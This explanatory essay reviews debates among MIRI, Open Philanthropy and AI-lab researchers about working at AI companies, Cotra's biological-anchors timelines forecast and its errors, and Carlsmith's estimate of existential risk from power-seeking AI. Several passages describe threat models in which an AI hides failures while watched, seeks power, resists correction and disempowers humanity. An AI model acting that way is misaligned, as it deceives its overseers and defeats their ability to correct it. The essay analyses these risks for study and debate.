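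The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of survival to the chance of extinction. On this scale, raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.2 percent counts for about as much as raising it from a third to a half, so small improvements matter even when the outlook is terrible. A pessimist could still justify working at an AI company if doing so helped even slightly. Arguing against joining requires also claiming that insiders do no good, or do harm.

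Yudkowsky made much of that claim in "AGI Ruin" in June 2022, and MIRI published a revised version in 2025. He argued that developers can experiment only on systems too weak to kill everyone, but their methods must work the first time on one that could. What an AI learns in safe training conditions has to carry over to very different, dangerous ones. Some failures may arise only once an AI is clever enough to hide them, for example by behaving well while its developers are watching.

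Yudkowsky thought that even if researchers looked inside a model and found it planning to kill people, the discovery would not save anyone. He thought about five other actors would be able to build a similarly dangerous model within two years of the leader, so if DeepMind refused to run its model, Facebook's lab could still destroy the world with its own. A careful company would therefore need an AI that was both safe and powerful enough to stop everyone else, and he saw nobody on course to build one. He also thought funders could spend a billion dollars on AI safety and get mostly noise, because the field attracts people who choose problems on which they can appear to succeed.

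This reasoning is also a problem for anyone who hopes to stop AI by boycotting the companies. If one careful company cannot stop the others by quitting, neither can a researcher who declines a job. MIRI's answer is to stop all the companies together. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Bourgon made policy and communications a higher priority than research and sought an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. If governments wouldn't agree to that yet, he wanted them to at least build the legal and technical means to shut projects down later. He thought this plan was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other he knew of.

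One person at MIRI dissented in a footnote to the update, arguing for keeping a substantial focus on research. The dissenter expected more to come from influencing decision makers at the laboratories than from winning regulation within three years.

Bensinger objected that much of the part of effective altruism concerned with AI risk works in practice as a talent pipeline for Anthropic. He also thought the OpenAI episode had exposed a recurring mistake. Open Philanthropy's circle had backed OpenAI because it looked better than DeepMind, and he doubted that they could tell a marginally better company from one good enough to succeed. Still, he thought there was about a 55 percent chance that effective altruism's overall effect on AI risk was positive, and he apologized for having sounded harsher than that.

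### The job-board dispute

In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who works on LessWrong at Lightcone, publicly asked 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that Open Philanthropy largely funded, to remove OpenAI's vacancies from its job board. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. The team had broken up that May, and press reports said that OpenAI had not kept its promise. OpenAI had also pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, under threat of losing their equity. Arnold doubted that newcomers could do much good at such a company.

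Conor Barnes, who ran the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI, but that he did not regard a listing as an endorsement. After the spring's news, 80,000 Hours had already cut its OpenAI listings to security jobs and direct safety work. He argued that even if OpenAI were reckless, the world would be better off if nobody stole its models.

Arnold and Barnes held similar opinions of OpenAI but disagreed about whether a job at an untrustworthy company can be useful. A disclaimer has limits, because people consult a careers charity to learn which jobs are worth taking. OpenAI's conduct had already moved 80,000 Hours some way toward Arnold's position before he wrote.

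### The case for working on the inside

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. In June 2022 he replied to "AGI Ruin" with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which began with a long list of points he agreed with, including that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that dangerous systems might come soon, and that the world might not respond usefully even if everyone recognized the danger.

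Christiano disagreed largely about how much developers can learn before the first critical try. He accepted that they must succeed on that try, but he thought earlier experiments could teach them a good deal. Developers could provoke small failures in weaker systems and test remedies, much as researchers do in other fields. He also thought it misleading to look for one decisive act that would end the danger. In his view, aligned systems could reduce it gradually by helping with alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and taking up the opportunities that a rogue AI would otherwise use to grow.

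If he is right, safety researchers have good reason to want access to the newest models, where new failures are likely to appear first, and the companies control that access. But Christiano also thought that nothing forces a company to solve alignment before building more powerful AI, which makes the institutional problem much harder. His work can support either side. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made models better at following instructions, which also made them better products.

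Carlsmith faced the choice himself in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy after almost seven years to join Anthropic. He would help design the document that describes how Claude, Anthropic's AI, should think and behave. He raised an objection to this work, that the worst danger probably comes from AIs that disobey such a document, however well it is written. He answered that an AI could also cause a catastrophe by obeying badly chosen instructions, and that the document might affect other risks, such as people using AI to seize power. He also wanted to see firsthand the conditions he had been writing about.

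Carlsmith tentatively concluded that Anthropic does not make the world more dangerous. He thought that a leading company can set good standards for testing, share credible evidence of danger and support regulation, and that Anthropic was unusually likely to do so. He judged that this outweighed its part in speeding up the AI race, though he was less sure than he would have liked. He also thought that somebody can do good inside a company that does harm overall, so his decision did not depend entirely on his view of Anthropic.

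He agreed with MIRI that the world should restrain AI development, but he thought that some people must also learn how to make AI safe, since many proposals for a pause aim to buy time for that work. He accepted that Anthropic already employed a worrying share of the field's talent and that he was adding to it. To protect his ability to speak, he agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there and would just tell it about his other writing on AI. He planned to stay financially able to leave, but recognized that a salary, shares and colleagues could still change his views.

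Carlsmith conceded more to MIRI than many critics of the companies would expect. He thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would destroy humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in it. He also thought no company had an adequate plan for superintelligence. He described the best available plan as getting lucky or having weaker AIs solve the problem under great time pressure. He thought a wiser world would forbid every company, including Anthropic, from building superintelligence given current knowledge.

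Carlsmith also thought that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race, and wished he were more confident that it would. A reader asked whether investors would simply replace its chief executive. Another reader answered that a trust controlled most of the board seats, but a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust's powers. What happened at OpenAI is a fair reason to doubt how far such arrangements would hold under pressure.

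### Christiano's return to OpenAI

Insiders can make a difference only if someone discovers the bad news and the company acts on it. OpenAI has since given Christiano a position where he could help with both.

Christiano returned to OpenAI in a supervisory role some time after it restructured in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. When he accepted, he said alignment remained a difficult technical problem. Karnofsky had also been asked to oversee safety in 2017, but Christiano's seat did not come with a $30 million grant, and Christiano knows the research first-hand.

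The appointment gave OpenAI's safety committee an experienced overseer, but it weakened outside scrutiny of AI models. Christiano was also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body where he had worked on evaluating leading AI models. He kept that job but would now recuse himself from all model evaluations there and from anything concerning OpenAI.

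## Yudkowsky's attack on the biological-anchors forecast

How soon transformative AI will arrive affects nearly everything MIRI and Open Philanthropy have argued about. Open Philanthropy had already treated an early arrival as a reason both to doubt MIRI's research and to fund OpenAI. Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, then spent more than a year trying to estimate how soon it would arrive. In September 2020 she posted *Draft report on AI timelines* on LessWrong. She wrote that many of the inputs were still in flux, and she asked readers not to pass the graphs around because the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view".

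### From brains to a date

Cotra forecast transformative AI indirectly, by asking in which year some AI project could first afford the computation to train a single model that would transform the world. Researchers count computation in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single steps of arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), she focused on computation partly because it is easy to measure, and partly because many deep learning methods were decades old and only became competitive once researchers had enough computation.

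Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the most widely read rationalist bloggers, went through Cotra's steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). She started from an estimate by her colleague Joe Carlsmith that a human brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The middle of that range comes from multiplying the brain's roughly 10¹⁵ synapses by about one spike per second each and roughly one operation per spike.

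Engineers might need more computation than nature does for the same result. Cotra compared human-made devices with natural ones, and AI systems with animals of similar computing power, such as a StarCraft-playing program with a honeybee. She settled on a tenfold penalty, so her transformative model needs 10¹⁶ operations per second to run, less than the 10¹⁷ a Japanese supercomputer could already do.

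Training a model takes far more computation than running it. At the ratio typical of existing networks, a model of this size would have about 10¹⁵ parameters, the numbers that training sets. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had about 10¹¹. Cotra used published trends in how much data networks of different sizes need to estimate that training would take 10³⁰ operations times a number she called the horizon.

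The horizon is roughly how long a model must work at a task before anyone can tell whether it did well. It might be a second for guessing the next word and years for running a company. A long task may still have a short horizon if it breaks into pieces, since a model that has learned to write good next sentences can write an essay by writing one sentence after another. Cotra did not know which horizon transformative work requires, so she used three ranges, from one second to about 17 minutes, from about 17 minutes to about 12 days, and from about 12 days to about 32 years.

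Cotra also tried three comparisons that do not depend on this chain of reasoning. The lifetime anchor treats growing up as training. Multiplying 10¹⁵ operations per second by the roughly 10⁹ seconds of childhood and youth gives 10²⁴ operations, barely more than GPT-3's training took. Cotra raised this figure considerably because otherwise someone should already have happened upon transformative AI. The evolution anchor counts the operations of every nervous system since the first neurons. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, with some 10²⁰ alive at a time, each performing about 10⁵ operations per second, for a total of 10⁴¹. This calculation treats every animal as a nematode worm because other animals add a negligible amount to the total. The genome anchor assumes a model with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but a very long horizon.

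| Anchor | Typical computation to train, with 2020 methods | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | more than all of them | 10% |

The computation figures are Epoch AI's medians after Cotra's adjustments. The weights come from Alexander, and Epoch AI gives those for the short and long horizons the other way round.

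In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations, so a model that needed 10³³ would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, many times the wealth of the world. Cotra expected three trends to make such a model affordable. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, until it levelled off after a millionfold fall. The most anyone would spend on one training run would reach $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years up to 1 percent of the largest country's annual output.

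As a rough calculation, if better algorithms and falling prices each halve the cost every two and a half years, each does so eight times between 2020 and 2040. Together they divide the cost by about 65,000, from ten quadrillion dollars to about $150 billion. Spending grows from $1 billion to about $180 billion over the same period, so somebody can afford the model around 2040. A model that needs ten times as much computation becomes affordable only about two and a half years later. The forecast is therefore much less sensitive to large errors about the brain than to small ones in the yearly rates.

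Cotra's full model replaced the single requirement with a wide range of probabilities and included limits on prices and spending, which moved the median later. It gave a 10 percent chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled that her own view in 2020 had been about the same, with a median of roughly 2050. She thought the model overstated the chance in the next few years, when a lack of data or testing might hold developers back even if they had the computation, and understated it in the long run, because by then researchers would probably have found another way to build transformative AI.

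### Earlier forecasts and the twenty-watt brain

Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated an old mistake in a more polished form. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), published that December, replied to her through a series of invented conversations with past forecasters and, finally, a character called "OpenPhil". At the time, MIRI's two-year grant from Open Philanthropy had only a few months left.

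Yudkowsky's main historical case was Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 forecast human-level AI for about 2010. Moravec estimated that the brain does 10¹³ operations per second and that supercomputers would match it by then. The hardware forecast was nearly right, since supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive. Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first, and no amount of care with that graph could make up for not knowing the other two.

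Later forecasters changed the biological quantity but kept the method. Ray Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would match the brain in 2023. Around 2006 someone on the internet added up all the computation evolution had used, got about 10⁴³ operations, and concluded that AGI was far off. Yudkowsky grouped Cotra with these forecasters because she too corrected her predecessors' choice of quantity, by estimating the computation needed for training, and derived a date from a hardware trend.

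Yudkowsky had made a failed forecast of his own in 1999, when he wrote that the most realistic date for an AI to leave humanity behind was 2020. He mentioned it in the essay because Luke Muehlhauser, the former MIRI director then at Open Philanthropy, read a draft and thought he should. Yudkowsky disliked the implication that his mistake meant nobody could do better.

Yudkowsky relied most on an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that chips and neurons use energy in completely different ways. He thought they would use computation just as differently, and that people took the comparison of computation seriously only because they knew less about it. Evolution's 10⁴¹ or 10⁴³ operations are the computation used by a blind search over animals, and human engineers don't search that way.

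Yudkowsky went further and claimed to know the direction of the error. Neurons can take only about 100 sequential steps in the time it takes to recognize something, while a chip can take billions, and a sequential machine can imitate a parallel one much more easily than the reverse. Brains also waste a great deal of energy pumping ions. He therefore thought a skilled designer could build a mind that used less computation than a brain. And because knowledge accumulates, the most efficient known way of building one requires less computation over time. If AGI came in 2040, he expected its makers to use a method nobody in 2021 knew how to carry out.

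Cotra's model already had a term for better algorithms, as the "OpenPhil" character points out. Yudkowsky answered by applying the model's assumed rate of improvement to the past. If algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, they would have become only about 50 times more efficient between 2006, before deep learning took off, and 2021. Somebody with 2006 methods and 50 times the computing power should then have been able to reproduce anything AI did in 2021, which he found absurd. He also teased Open Philanthropy that its median was thirty years away. Charles Platt had observed that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years in the future, and Yudkowsky suspected that the model's adjustable inputs had helped Cotra reach that number.

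Yudkowsky took seriously the objection that unknown methods could also make AI harder, as they had for Moravec, who never counted the computation needed for training. He answered that this amount should lie somewhere between what evolution used, learning by accident, and what a child uses, learning a lot from little experience. He expected new methods to bring AI closer to the child, so on balance he thought Cotra's date was too late.

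### Karnofsky's reply

Karnofsky replied the same month in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). His main complaint was that Yudkowsky had attacked an assumption Cotra never made, that deep learning would produce transformative AI. She reasoned that by the time anybody could afford the brute-force route, somebody would probably have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. On this reading, the calculation gives a soft upper limit on the date, and new methods can only make the date earlier. Cotra had said this herself, and she used the result as a central estimate only because she thought other considerations, such as unforeseen obstacles, pointed to a later date.

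Karnofsky found one passage in which Yudkowsky did attack the upper limit. The limit holds only if the brute-force route works at all, and Yudkowsky thought it probably didn't. He guessed that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size Cotra calculated, would stop improving not far past GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky agreed that the exact design might not be enough, but he thought something close to it, with decades of new ideas added, was a strong candidate. This disagreement about deep learning was the crux, but Yudkowsky had spent most of his essay on other things.

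Karnofsky said he would happily forecast from watts if the facts were similar to those for computation. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, show insect-like abilities at around an insect's power, and start to see and recognize speech as it came within a few orders of magnitude of a brain's power. He believed this was roughly what had happened with computation. He did not think 10⁴³ operations was a good median, but he could not see how it was irrelevant, since humans can surely use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

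A LessWrong reader objected that this last step was exactly what Yudkowsky disputed, since he held that evolution and human research explore different paths and the length of one is no guide to the length of the other. Karnofsky replied that this difference doesn't refute a guess that human research, the cleverer process, will need no more computation than evolution did. He also pointed out that even the evolution anchor gave about a 50 percent chance of transformative AI this century, which most people in 2021 would have found startling.

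Karnofsky guessed from Yudkowsky's tone that Yudkowsky expected transformative AI between 2025 and 2040. If so, Karnofsky argued, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020, made with no roadmap, was impressively close compared with the common view that no such AI was coming. He also disputed Platt's law, which holds that forecasts always put advanced AI about 30 years away. His own median was 40 years away, and he knew people who had read Cotra's work and settled on 15 or fewer. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, plotted past forecasts and found that they fitted a 30-year rule only after he dropped those beyond 2100.

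Karnofsky's median of about 2060 was later than Cotra's, even though he thought her model probably erred toward late dates. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, written in the summer of 2021, he judged that the model was more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive, particularly in its treatment of long tasks. But he preferred to be cautious when making such a dramatic claim, and this outweighed his reasons for an earlier date.

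### Alexander's first verdict

Not all rationalists sided with Yudkowsky. Alexander described the comments on LessWrong as "pretty negative". Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, had called Cotra's work the best thing ever written on AI timelines. He thought she had overestimated the computation needed, but saw that as a reason to change the inputs and keep the framework.

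Carl Shulman, a researcher with ties to both MIRI and Open Philanthropy, wrote the top-rated reply. He argued that growth in computing power had driven most AI progress, both directly and by letting researchers run more experiments, so new methods tend to appear once the hardware can support them. If he was right, hardware trends are some evidence of when new ideas will come. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether an old chess or Go method could match a modern one if given more computation. Mark Xu answered that every method has a range in which more computation helps, and that new methods mainly extend that range.

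Paul Christiano gave evidence from chess that supports both sides. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer championship on about 50 times less computation, while modern hardware would have made the same win well over 1,000 times cheaper. Hardware therefore mattered much more by 1995 standards. But the 1995 algorithms could not have reached the 2015 standard on any practical amount of computation, so software mattered far more by that standard. Gains in algorithms look small when the task is old and easy, like the one Cotra used to estimate her rate of algorithmic progress, and large when the task is at the limit of what machines can do.

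Alexander tested the model by changing several inputs at once. He reweighted the anchors, cut the spending limit tenfold, slowed economic growth and the fall in hardware prices, and made algorithms improve faster. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Some of these changes made AI come sooner and others made it come later, so the test could not show how much a single wrong rate might matter.

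He still worried that the method might be nonsense, and imagined a Victorian who noticed that the Moon travels through space and predicted spaceships for the year when ocean liners would be as big as the Moon. Shulman's argument and the comparisons between natural and human-made devices persuaded him that computation was a better guide to AI than size was to spaceflight. He gave Cotra's work faint praise, writing "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it". Her date was close to what he already believed. Yudkowsky had offered him only a sense that AI would come early, and he did not know what to do with it.

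### What the growth rates turned out to be

Alexander revisited the forecast in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. By then the serious estimates he knew of ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and he no longer found a median in the 2050s plausible. He relied on a 2025 review by John Crox that compared recent data from Epoch AI with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, an Open Philanthropy researcher who extended her model in 2023.

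The key quantity is effective compute, the computation used to train an AI multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. They were close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper, so they more or less foresaw the data center boom. They missed that companies would also train for longer. Their largest error by far was in algorithms, which they expected to improve by about 30 percent a year but which improved by about 200 percent.

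The middle of Cotra's range is roughly twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10¹², above GPT-3. The number of years needed to close that gap is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 3.6 times | 21.6 |
| Forecast, but with the real training computation | about 4.7 times | about 18 |
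| Forecast, but with the real algorithmic progress | about 8.3 times | about 13 |
| As measured | 10.7 times | 11.7 |

Counted from 2020, the gap closes around 2042 at the forecast rate and around 2032 at the measured rate. This calculation simplifies the full model, which uses a range of requirements and lets growth slow down, but it shows that algorithms account for most of the ten-year difference. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the model gave 2030.

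Cotra had based her rate on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers could aim directly at a simple benchmark but not yet at a transformative model. Later work showed that progress on an easy task, where researchers have already found the big savings, can look ten times slower than progress on a hard one, so Cotra should have shortened the halving time instead. It has since been measured at seven or eight months.

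Cotra had warned readers that algorithmic progress was the input she had researched least. A blogger called Nostalgebraist complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organization Apollo Research, also expected faster algorithms and criticized Cotra for entering key rates as fixed numbers instead of ranges. Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* put the most likely period at 2025 to 2040. Using ranges would probably have shown how heavily the date depended on algorithms. As it was, Cotra gave less than a 10 percent chance to a date as early as the median forecast of 2026.

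Cotra's choice of anchors drew the most ridicule but did little to distort her forecast. According to Alexander, the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, and keeping only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested that social pressure had lengthened Cotra's estimates, perhaps without her noticing, but admitted that the idea is very hard to test. Cotra gave a technical reason, sensible at the time, for assuming slower algorithmic progress. But she also used what she saw as a likely upper limit as her central estimate, and Karnofsky added another decade. Each of these cautious adjustments moved the date later, and none was needed. There is a separate dispute about whether these dates influenced Open Philanthropy's grants.

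Yudkowsky was therefore right that the date was too late. Alexander gave him only part of the credit, because by February 2026 no new paradigm had replaced deep learning. Companies had built larger models, and effective compute had tracked their progress fairly well. The biggest change came in 2024, when developers began letting models spend more computation thinking before they answered, but Alexander did not think this was the kind of break Yudkowsky had meant. Yudkowsky's guess that the GPT design would stall near GPT-4 is defensible only on a strict reading of the word "exact", since developers changed the training methods along the way. Alexander thought Yudkowsky's broader argument held up, which was that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find something faster first. AI would therefore come early either way, and deep learning got there before a new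 method did.

Yudkowsky deserves a little more credit than Alexander gave him. The second of his three unknowns was the growth of knowledge about how to build AI, which he said nobody could graph, and the forecast failed at the input that was supposed to measure that growth. His complaint about 2006 methods was in effect that algorithms had improved much faster than Cotra assumed. But he was wrong that the method could never do better. He had written that two years before the end of the world, somebody would publish another biological estimate putting AGI thirty years away. With the measured rates, a version of Cotra's model puts AGI about five years after Crox's review.

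Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had worked at an institute funded by Open Philanthropy, explained the error differently. Replying to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he agreed that the original dates were too late, but mainly because Cotra left out the speed-up that AI itself would give to AI research. Davidson's 2023 model added this effect and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Alexander doubted that it explained the miss, because growth had already far exceeded the forecast in early 2026, when AI had barely begun to speed up research. The two explanations are compatible, since faster algorithms explain why effective compute was ahead of schedule by 2025, while help from AI affects how quickly developers make the remaining progress.

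### Yudkowsky's own dates

Yudkowsky's accuracy is harder to judge because he refused to give a forecast. In the 2021 essay, he wrote that naming specific years was harmful, that putting numbers on his intuitions might make them worse, and that thinking about timelines was bad for people's mental health. He conceded only that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050.

People have therefore looked for dates in Yudkowsky's other remarks. In 2017 he made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether AI would end the world by 2030. Alexander read the terms as even odds, though he thought the offer was not completely serious. In 2022 Yudkowsky said that a newly conceived child had a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, which would be in about 2028. That is alarming but barely narrows down his forecast, because it is compatible with a median of 2028 or of 2040.

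These remarks are also about extinction, whereas Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI. Yudkowsky expects extinction to follow soon after, so for him the dates are nearly the same. If he is wrong about that, transformative AI could arrive in 2029 and Caplan could still win the bet. Yudkowsky would then have been much closer than Cotra on timing but wrong about extinction, which he thought mattered most.

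The evidence so far suggests that Yudkowsky judged the timing of AI better, while Cotra better explained how it would arrive. Her mistake was also more useful than his, because she had published her inputs and Crox could find the wrong one, replace it and get a new date. Yudkowsky's intuition can't be corrected that way, and nobody can tell whether it came from insight into AI or from a general tendency to expect it soon, which had already misled him in 1999. Karnofsky made a related complaint in 2021, saying that Yudkowsky seemed to expect AI sooner than Cotra did, and by a different path, but did not really argue for it.

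### Where forecasts stand

Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, and in February 2026 Alexander guessed that it had probably moved earlier since. He thought Crox's 2030 matched the general mood among forecasters. Those who still gave much later dates mostly expected deep learning to lead nowhere, while Cotra had assumed the opposite. If 2030 is roughly right, her original median was about two decades too late.

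Forecasters can also track how long the tasks that AI completes would take a person, an idea close to Cotra's horizon. Alexander relied on measurements by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. By early 2026 AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds, were progressing through tasks that take hours, and had almost reached tasks that take a full day. The AI Futures Project's team guessed that AI would have to complete tasks that take a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own improvement. Shah had said this effect was missing from Cotra's model. Alexander cautioned that METR's measurements do not translate perfectly into real work.

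## Carlsmith's five percent estimate and MIRI's objection to it

Cotra estimated when powerful AI would arrive, and her colleague Carlsmith examined whether it would end in disaster. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he recalled that their team had summed up the ideas it was investigating as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". His report on "AI bad" put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at about 5 percent. MIRI's leaders thought this was far too low and blamed his method.

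Like Cotra, Carlsmith spoke only for himself. In *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he called his views rough and unstable and said they were not Open Philanthropy's "institutional views".

### Six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) focuses on AI systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion; they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives; and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Power helps with almost any objective, so a system with a flawed objective would have a reason to seize power and resist correction, unlike a nuclear leak, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup.

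Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
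| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was most doubtful about the third and fifth premises. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power, but a developer needs only one that behaves well in the conditions it actually meets. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before deployment, and fear of lawsuits and public anger to discourage careless releases. On the fifth premise, he noted that a trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far less severe than humans losing control. People might contain the first serious failures and then tighten the rules.

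Carlsmith warned readers not to rely much on his overall estimate. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He added that most people he discussed the subject with were friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

### The multiple stage fallacy

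Yudkowsky had been criticizing this kind of calculation for years. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an online explanation of his argument, uses a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as its main example. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance at each, which multiplies to about 2 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump about 75 percent.

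According to Yudkowsky, forecasters who multiply stages tend to go wrong in three ways. They fail to imagine how much they would have learned by the time the early stages had come true. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. Trump, for example, never needed to win the convention fight that was Silver's last stage. They prefer moderate probabilities, so a long enough list makes almost anything look unlikely. He called the approach "a doomed methodology" and recommended that nobody use it.

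Silver's error is a vivid example but weak evidence against the method in general. People remember it because Trump won, and nobody keeps track of the long-shot candidates who failed at the second stage as predicted. Even according to the explanation of Yudkowsky's argument, a low initial probability for Trump may have been reasonable.

Carlsmith's total is nonetheless very sensitive to small changes made in the same direction:

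| Change to Carlsmith's probabilities | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| First five premises 10 percentage points lower | 1.8% |
| First five premises 10 percentage points higher | 12.0% |
| Half as much doubt about every premise (65% becomes 82.5%, 40% becomes 70%, and so on) | 29% |

Few people could justify choosing 65 percent over 75 percent on a question like this, yet raising five such estimates by ten points more than doubles the resulting risk. Estimates that are slightly too low at every step therefore produce a total that is much too low.

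### Soares's review

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers, including Soares, to criticize the draft. MIRI still relied partly on its 2020 grant, but Soares probably risked little by being blunt, since Open Philanthropy had asked for criticism.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares praised the report as clear and well reasoned but rejected its estimate. Carlsmith had also offered a version of the argument with only three premises, which came to about 5 percent as well. Soares assigned those premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 77 percent. Most of his remaining hope was that AI would take longer to arrive than he expected.

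Soares disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about how competent people would be. Carlsmith thought developers would probably not release a system that looked dangerous. Soares expected them to persuade themselves to release it, or to do so because a rival state had already stolen a copy and was being even more reckless. He thought this would end badly if alignment took longer than the time between the first sufficiently capable system and someone's decision to deploy one, even if alignment was not extraordinarily difficult.

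Soares also doubted that humanity would get a useful warning. He thought an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would usually be able to kill everyone, so few systems would be capable of only the smaller disaster. He expected people to waste any warning they did get, arguing that Covid-19 had been a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and governments still had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous.

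Soares then argued that a forecaster who is "reasonably uncertain" about each of *n* steps will tend toward a total probability of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between the two. Soares also thought the steps were not independent. If the first few came true as described, whoever had listed them probably understood the situation, so the later ones should look very likely.

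He also tested himself. He guessed that Carlsmith's longer list would give him a lower total than the shorter one, then filled it in with 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent. These multiply to 69 percent, eight points below his first answer, which he took as a sign that he had not fully escaped the fallacy either.

Carlsmith replied in notes alongside the review that some predictions really do require several separate things to happen, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He argued that the skill is to divide an argument where it naturally divides. He thought the case for catastrophe needed at least three distinct claims: that AI will arrive, that alignment is a real problem, and that people will fail to solve it. He thought a reasonable person could doubt each for different reasons.

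On warnings, Carlsmith found the example of virus research fairly compelling and was considering a higher probability for the fifth premise. But he thought that if an AI killed 50 million people before anyone got it under control, governments would ban research and threaten to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might change attitudes but thought it too narrow a possibility to count on.

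### Does the objection hold?

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is valid if each is conditional on the earlier ones, as Carlsmith's were. The question is whether he raised the later probabilities enough to account for the earlier steps having occurred.

A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose a disaster needs three steps, and society is equally likely to be careless or careful. Each step has a 90 percent chance if society is careless and a 10 percent chance if it is careful. Someone who doesn't know which it is would give each step 50 percent on its own, and multiplying these gives 12.5 percent. The correct answer is 36.5 percent, because once the first step has happened, society is probably careless. The chance of the second step is then 82 percent, and if that happens too, the chance of the third is 89 percent.

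Carlsmith's conditional figures do not climb like this, since two of the later ones are only 40 percent. That is a mistake only if something links the premises as strongly as carelessness does in the example. Carlsmith suggested a few possible links, including very rapid progress, general incompetence, and Yudkowsky simply being right about most things. But he saw little connection between how soon AI arrives and how hard it is to align. Soares, however, would have been much more hopeful about survival if AI came after 2070.

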